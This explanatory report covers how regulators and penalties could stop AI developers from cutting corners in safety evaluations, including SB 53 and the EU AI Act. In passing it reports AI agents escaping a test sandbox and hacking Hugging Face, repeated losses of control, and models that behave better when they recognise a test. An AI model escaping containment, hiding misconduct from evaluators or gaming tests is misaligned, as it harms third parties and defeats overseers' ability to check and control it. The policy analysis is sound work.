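# Remedies that deter AI developers from cutting corners in safety evaluation

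## What does it mean to cut corners in an AI safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or tests the safeguards meant to contain them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their most capable systems, known as frontier models, before releasing them. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected network, and whether it deceives its users. A developer cuts corners when it releases a model after testing it less than its own rules, the law or ordinary scientific care require, or after reporting less than it found. This saves the developer time and money, while much of the risk falls on other people.

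### From training to release

A frontier model's abilities emerge during training rather than being designed one by one, so developers do not know what they have built until they test it, as Barnett and Thiergart observed in *Declare and Justify* (2024). The paper describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators list ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that are safer stand-ins for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some step such as withholding it until the risk has been dealt with. If it fails, the developer infers that the model is probably not dangerous. The reliability of that inference depends on how well the proxy tasks were chosen and how much effort went into elicitation, the field's word for drawing out everything a model can do.

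A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, scored 56% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI had set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four such biology tests, so OpenAI classed it as "High" in that field and kept the matching safeguards in place. In cybersecurity it reached the next level up, "Critical", at which OpenAI's rules call for safeguards even on use inside the company.

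Developers then test the safeguards themselves. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Outside groups do part of this testing, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one case. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to OpenAI's unreleased model on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

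OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day. A system card accompanies a model and reports its evaluations and safeguards. For most outsiders, it is the main evidence that the testing took place.

### Who approves a release

An approval decision is any decision, based on safety evidence, about whether a model may be deployed. It comes after the test reports and before the launch. A regulator or a buyer can make it, but the developer usually does. For Astra, OpenAI set the threshold, judged that the model might cross it, and planned who would get access to the riskiest abilities.

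American law gives the federal government little say over AI model releases. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to offer the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The Director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for which models the order covers and also decides whether a given model meets it. Mingyan Liu criticised this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).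 Officials do apply informal pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to stagger a release so that safety evaluations could come first.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and has worked with the leading developers, points out in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that companies give evaluators access voluntarily.

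It is often unclear who makes safety decisions inside AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause, and didn't specify who had the final say or a veto. Seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Vague wording also makes it hard to show that a developer broke a promise.

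### The forms it takes

The most obvious way to cut corners is to skip a test, but outsiders can rarely prove that a developer did so. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a stronger, much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card that covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author reported that they could find no published safety test of Pro. They later added a correction saying that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software on top, so the tests of Thinking cover some of the risk. This makes the case weaker than the title suggests, but some concern remains because the extra software makes the product more capable, and OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology for that reason. OpenAI may also have tested GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results.

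Evaluators sometimes get very little time with a model. Apollo had three days with Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days, and Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. Those details come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of disclosed testing times compiled with AI help and spot checks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. All of these periods are for outside evaluators, and a developer's own staff may have tested for much longer.

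Weak elicitation is harder to spot. In 2024 Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues noted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). A refusal looks like a wrong answer, so the score understates what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. The difference can be large enough to move a score across a threshold. On 60 questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success.

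A developer can also have one version tested and ship another. METR, which measures how well models work autonomously, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of GPT-4.5 before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Some mismatch is hard to avoid when developers keep adjusting a model until launch. But SecureBio received two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks apart, both with the same underlying checkpoint. One refused 2% of requests and the other refused 100%, so a result for one would have been badly wrong for the other.

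Launching a model before the results are in can also be a way of cutting corners. An early example of such a launch is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, while the outside experts it had recruited to attack the model had access from early March until late June. Testing after a launch can be a sign of diligence, and is a shortcut only if the approval decision needed the missing results.

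Late or missing publication is the easiest form of corner-cutting to see. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, despite public commitments to governments. Google later published a thin one. That July, xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, according to Fortune (2025).

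### Results before and after safeguards

Selective reporting distorts what outsiders learn from safety tests, even when the tests themselves are sound. In its crudest form, the developer publishes only a reassuring conclusion. In 2024, Meta publicly reported its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, stating that it had found no meaningful uplift for malicious users. A subtler form is to publish results only for the model with its safeguards on. Google did this for Gemini 1.5 the same year, when customers could remove the safeguards by retraining the model on data of their choice.

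Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both sets of results, because they answer different questions. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker gains if the protections fail, whether through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats them), retraining or theft of the model. A test with safeguards estimates what someone can get through ordinary access. Neither settles whether a release is safe, and the right decision depends on the combination:

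| Dangerous abilities without safeguards | Refusal of dangerous requests with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe to release, even for download |
| None found | Weak | Perhaps safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Found | Strong | Perhaps safe through a controlled interface; unsafe to release for download |
| Found | Weak | No deployment until the safeguards are stronger |

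*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the same argument from the research group FAR.AI, includes a small demonstration. OpenAI's 2024 models o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on questions about hazardous chemistry. When asked for dangerous help, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and used mild questions that would not trigger refusals, so the results illustrate the method but do not establish how safe either model is.

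One objection to publishing detailed results is that they could guide attackers. Bowen and colleagues would let companies send the sensitive parts to government agencies, and publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold. Practice has since moved in their direction. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests with the safeguards disabled, and warns that the public product performs differently. Their case has also grown stronger, because one model may now ship with more than one set of protections. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and gave vetted users the same model, named Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so a single refusal rate could not describe both.

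### Evasion, carelessness and honest error

The same defect in safety evidence can result from deliberate evasion, carelessness or bad luck. A developer is deliberately evasive if it knows that its testing falls short and goes ahead anyway, or if it arranges the test so that an awkward result never appears. It is careless if reasonable attention would have prevented the defect. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. A mistake like this may be careless or unlucky, depending on what checks the team had run.

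An evaluation error is honest when the developer does the work competently but the science is too immature to give a reliable answer. For example, some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research reports that when researchers removed such reasoning from OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo also found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41–51% of samples. No one yet has a dependable way to correct for it.

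A penalty can deter evasion, because evasion is a deliberate choice, and it can make careful testing worth paying for. But it cannot produce a test that nobody knows how to build, and a developer that fears punishment for honest error may test less or disclose less. Research helps with missing tests, as does the deeper access to models' internal workings that Apollo asks for. What counts as honest error also changes over time, because once evaluators know that a kind of test misleads, relying on it without a caveat starts to look careless.

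Outsiders often cannot tell why safety results are missing. When Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked key results, the AI governance specialist Kevin Bankston suggested to Fortune that the company had not finished its tests before release. He also offered the innocent explanation that Google might have finished them and be holding the results until the model left "preview". Any remedy that depends on intent will require evidence that outsiders often lack.

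### Why developers are tempted

Leads in this industry are short. Mahajan and the co-author guess that GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, was the best model on some biology tasks until Opus 4.6 appeared eight weeks later. Delaying a launch for 20 business days of outside testing would use up half of that lead. The delay is usually shorter because developers can run tests alongside other preparations, but a company that waits also has to trust its rivals to wait. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors' models, which could let developers' standards fall together.

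The developer collects the revenue from an early launch. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital's network or make a pathogen, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision to launch. Damage to its reputation and possible lawsuits shift some of that loss back to the developer, but only if someone traces the harm to it.

Four remedies could raise the price of a shortcut:

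- Evidence exclusion: whoever makes the approval decision refuses to count safety evidence produced in breach of the testing rules, much as American courts exclude the fruits of illegal police searches.
- Personal liability: a fine, damages award, professional ban or prosecution falls on an individual.
- Deployment halt: an order delays, suspends or withdraws the model.
- Company fine: the developer itself pays for the breach.

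## What penalties do AI developers face today, and have any been imposed?

Lawmakers have mostly chosen company fines as the remedy. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that lets the state's attorney general seek fines from large developers that breach their safety duties. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power, with a much higher maximum fine. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and no fine, settlement or ruling under it had become public by early December. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. The most serious case so far over a developer's testing is California's suit against OpenAI, which the state brought under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

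### Duties, enforcers and maximum fines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) falls most heavily on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). With every new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

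A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a qualifying incident, or makes a misleading statement about its risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The Act gives no official the power to block or recall a model.

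New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. Legislators cut these ceilings to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Every three months, large developers will have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California imposes a similar duty. The summaries go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, while the attorney general brings any case. The department can decide whether to pass incident reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and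 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It resembles the other two laws but also requires a yearly outside audit. The maximum fines match New York's, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't apply until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Until then, Illinois can't fine developers for breaking their own frameworks.

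In all three states, enforcement depends on one office's willingness to sue. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their Acts. California does not expressly bar them, but only its attorney general can seek the civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU describes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. If a provider breaches its duties intentionally or negligently, Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, and can fine the provider if it refuses.

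The EU duty to adopt a safety framework began in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Under the Act, the power to fine was due to begin a year later, and a vendor's guide from Enterprise DNA (2026), published three months before that date, still listed August 2026 as the start of enforcement. It is unclear whether the Commission has since opened a proceeding against any developer.

| Law | Duty that touches evaluation | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
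|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for each new model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
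| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duties August 2025; fines scheduled for August 2026 |

The maximum fines differ enormously for a large company. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation would be $1 million, or less than an hour of revenue. The maximum EU fine would be $300 million, or about eleven days of revenue.

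### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it reviews the evidence before deployment. The law leaves the content to the company and does not prescribe any test, threshold or safeguard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The company is then legally required to follow whatever it writes.

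There is a reasonable case for writing a law this way. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might already require developers to run some that no longer measure anything useful. SB 53 also gave legal force to promises that had been voluntary.

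In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

However, the law makes it risky to promise much. Suppose one company promises outside evaluators 20 business days with every new model, and a second company makes no promise about timing. Both then give evaluators ten days. The first company has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second has complied, even though the two models received the same testing. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to shorten the promise or add the words "where practicable". The company can do this at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a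 material change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains plenty of qualified wording. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and that most of its tiers for loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model) "remain exploratory". It names this document as its framework under SB 53, and keeps its older Preparedness Framework partly to cover practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore keep its more ambitious commitments in a document that it hasn't designated as the binding one.

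This doesn't prove that SB 53 weakened the wording. Stelling and colleagues found similar hedges in companies' frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect, and some hedges are honest because nobody yet knows how to measure loss of control well. There are also limits on how much a company can weaken its commitments. SB 53 requires it to address all ten topics, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more specific commitments. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, so a misleading promise can still break the law if it is moved to another document. But a company can reduce its exposure to this rule by saying less about how it manages those risks.

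### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it, at this rating, to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not added them.

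OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so its silence since then is little indication of whether one is under way.

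The dispute shows that under a law like SB 53, a company whose framework has two plausible readings can adopt the more convenient one after its model is ready. Courts could discourage this by reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts, but no court has had the chance to decide whether SB 53 works that way.

The group's second set of allegations, in September 2026, concerned the new framework, which set out four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI described three tiers of increasing danger for each category except manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but had not published a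 tier for any of them in any category. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document explained how its practices align with regulations. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating. The Midas Project answered that the framework does not include an assessment of loss of control, a danger OpenAI had been warning about since the summer.

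OpenAI has a fair point about the tiers. Its framework does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" allows it to omit some. For cybersecurity and biology, its system cards report much of the same information under different labels. Missing labels alone would be a minor complaint.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI writes in the same framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it documents the results of its risk assessments in the reports SB 53 requires. The statute requires the company to publish a summary of those results by the time it deploys the model. OpenAI therefore should have published a summary of its assessment or, if it made none, needs to explain why one was not appropriate or practicable for a model as capable as Astra. OpenAI might reply that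 its published tests for deception amount to such an assessment. A court would then have to decide how closely a summary must follow the framework's own categories.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realized that it came from OpenAI's own test. SB 53 did not require anyone to report the incident, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that month.

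The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four branches require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it exempts evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED concluded that this exemption covered OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not intend the agents to escape. Even without the exemption, the attack would meet the definition only if someone showed both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but by September he was describing what had happened as a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the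 first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A few weeks after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It proposed making developers monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. SB 53 now mainly regulates what companies publish, and these changes would bring it closer to regulating how they test.

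In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the proposal could create a regulatory "moat", though he adds that the protections might still be necessary. Established developers can afford the extra staff and monitoring more easily than newer rivals can. OpenAI made much the same argument against state regulation in 2025. The objection is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and would become stronger if legislators extended the new requirements to smaller companies.

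OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that the issue is real. A developer that voluntarily accepts such costs and delays has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same, and in this case that may also be in the public interest.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

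No court has yet tested the allegations in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their usual safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, he says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

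Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and some redacted messages.

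OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The remaining disputes are over whether OpenAI should have foreseen this, whether its public assurances were deceptive, and whether its conduct was unlawful.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53. Both laws are much older and broader than SB 53, and neither requires the state to show that an event met the definition of a critical safety incident or that OpenAI violated a particular provision of its framework. But the state has to persuade a judge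 to apply general language to a new kind of conduct, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading assurance, the total could be thousands of times larger. The orders may matter more than the money, because they could govern for years how OpenAI tests its models.

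OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The company said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

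The complaint about being singled out has some merit. According to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed by July that models had escaped containment, and other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. If states sue only the companies that disclose problems, the rest will learn to disclose less. But Bonta's case is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little. If a court penalised OpenAI for the gap between 80 incidents and 27, companies would have a reason to report more.

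The suit also differs from a case about cutting corners in evaluation, because OpenAI was running a demanding test with the safeguards off, which is what researchers such as Bowen and colleagues want developers to do. The alleged fault is in how OpenAI contained and monitored the test. A court order would need to distinguish between switching off safeguards for a test and containing or monitoring that test poorly. A company that feared liability for switching off safeguards might stop doing so, which would make its evaluations safer to run but less informative.

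Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer protection law, according to PPC Land (2026). According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The case concerns harm from a consumer product more than the quality of frontier safety tests. Like California's, it shows that a state can act against a developer without a law written for AI.

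### Federal testing under unpublished criteria

The federal government has no comparable fine for poor safety testing. Early access under the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, so a company that declines breaks no rule. But officials can apply pressure in other ways, and that same month they restricted Anthropic's models by a separate order. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that only users the US government had selected could try OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. A delay or restricted launch like this could easily cost a developer more than the maximum fine under SB 53.

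Critics object to the secrecy of the White House's testing framework, which was still unpublished in September. Without seeing the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one, or whether officials treated two companies alike. Developers that haven't seen the criteria can't adjust their conduct to meet them, which weakens deterrence.

The government has a legitimate reason to keep part of the framework confidential. Publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers and reveal what the National Security Agency knows about weaknesses in important systems. That would justify withholding the test questions, but it is harder to see why it would justify withholding the general standard, the procedure or the grounds for a decision. SB 53 offers a model for separating the two. It lets a developer redact its published documents to protect public safety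 or national security, but the developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

Congress could replace much of this arrangement. On 2 June 2026, the day after the executive order, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on the Californian, New York and Illinois measures, which it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a bipartisan draft that week. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal law that copied California's would have developers across the country write their own safety frameworks, which would give them the same incentive to promise little. If it instead displaced the state laws without setting penalties, it would remove the only fines that American legislators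 have so far written specifically for frontier safety frameworks.

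## When does a penalty change behaviour?

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a choice with costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere, as Becker (1974) argued in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. For a company, the idea reduces to a short formula. A penalty deters a breach when

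p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, F is the cost of the penalty, and G is the gain from the breach. If a breach is worth $10 million and the chance of punishment is one in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 million.

A company may also lose customers or standing when a breach becomes public. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this reputational loss to the fine in an example based on India's data-protection law. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the assumed reputational loss is 1 billion. The company then does better to comply if the chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion follows when the fine is 25 times the cost of complying,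 as it is here, but not when the fine is much smaller than the gain from not complying.

### Limits of the formula

Research on crime suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, whereas the formula gives p and F equal weight. Under the formula, a 1% chance of a $2 billion fine should deter as well as a certain fine of $20 million. That would favour huge but rare fines, since a legislature can raise a fine by changing a number, while detection takes inspectors and courts. Tyler, in a review for the research company NSI (2024), ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, its speed second and its severity last. The US National Institute of Justice reports that scientists have found no evidence that a harsher prison experience makes people less likely to reoffend. One explanation is that getting caught brings disgrace whatever the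 official punishment. Most of this research concerns individuals, so it is only a rough guide to how a company will react.

Delay weakens a penalty. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine paid in three years costs a company three quarters as much as the same fine paid today. Delay also makes it more likely that the managers who approved the breach will have moved on before the penalty arrives.

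A company also cannot lose more than it owns. A start-up with $50 million in assets has little more reason to avoid a $1 billion fine than a $100 million one, because either would bankrupt it. This matters for AI because the harm from a badly tested model could exceed the developer's assets, and the owners would not pay the excess.

Finally, a company's shareholders pay the fines that result from its employees' decisions. A manager who expects a bonus for an early launch may skip a test even when p × F is larger than G for the company. An employee who fears blame may instead be more cautious than the shareholders would like.

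### A worked example

Suppose a developer can release a model 7 days earlier by skipping a safety test, and each day is worth $30 million. The gain is then $210 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's law allows for one violation, cannot deter the developer even if detection is certain.

An order to halt deployment for 18 days would cost the developer $540 million, so it deters if p, the chance of discovering the shortcut, is above 210/540, or about 39%. The value of a day appears in both the gain and the penalty, so it cancels out and leaves 7/18, the days saved divided by the days halted. A regulator can therefore set the length of a halt without knowing the developer's revenue, if it knows how many days the shortcut saved and how likely it was to discover the shortcut.

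| Consequence if caught | Cost to the developer | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Pause to run the skipped 7-day test | $210 million | 100%, and then the developer only breaks even |
| Fine of 3% of annual revenue | About $330 million | Above 64% |
| 18-day halt | $540 million | Above 39% |
| 70-day halt | $2.1 billion | Above 10% |

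Requiring a developer to run the test it skipped is the weakest time-based penalty. The developer is no worse off if caught than if it had tested in the first place, and it saves seven days if it isn't caught. If it can keep selling the model while it runs the test, it loses almost nothing even when it is certain to be caught.

A fine set as a share of revenue works much like a halt. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum share of 3% for providers of general-purpose models. The row for a 3% fine is calculated as if the $30 million a day were the developer's entire revenue. Three per cent of a year's revenue is then about eleven days' worth, and 7/11 is roughly 64%. For a developer that earns most of its money from other products, the same fine would be larger relative to the gain from one early launch.

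These calculations are greatly simplified. Some customers will wait for a delayed product, which reduces both the gain from an early launch and the cost of a halt. The daily value cancels out only if a day on the market is worth the same at launch as during the halt. A day may be worth more during a halt, because withdrawing a product that customers already depend on can drive them to a rival for good. It may be worth much less if the developer has already replaced the model. An 18-day halt six months after launch could then cost almost nothing. Leads in this industry can last as little as eight weeks, so a halt imposed slowly may deter very little.

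A developer that sells to hospitals or governments might lose far more from a public finding that it skipped a safety test than from the fine. In this example, though, even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine could deter the shortcut only if the reputational loss exceeded $209 million.

### Fines on paper mills

Some of the most useful evidence on how companies respond to fines comes from water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of organic waste and suspended solids every month, so the records showed violations whether or not a regulator acted on them. The study examined how each mill's compliance related to the fines its regulator had recently imposed on it and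 on other mills, controlling for inspections, seasons, and differences between states and mills.

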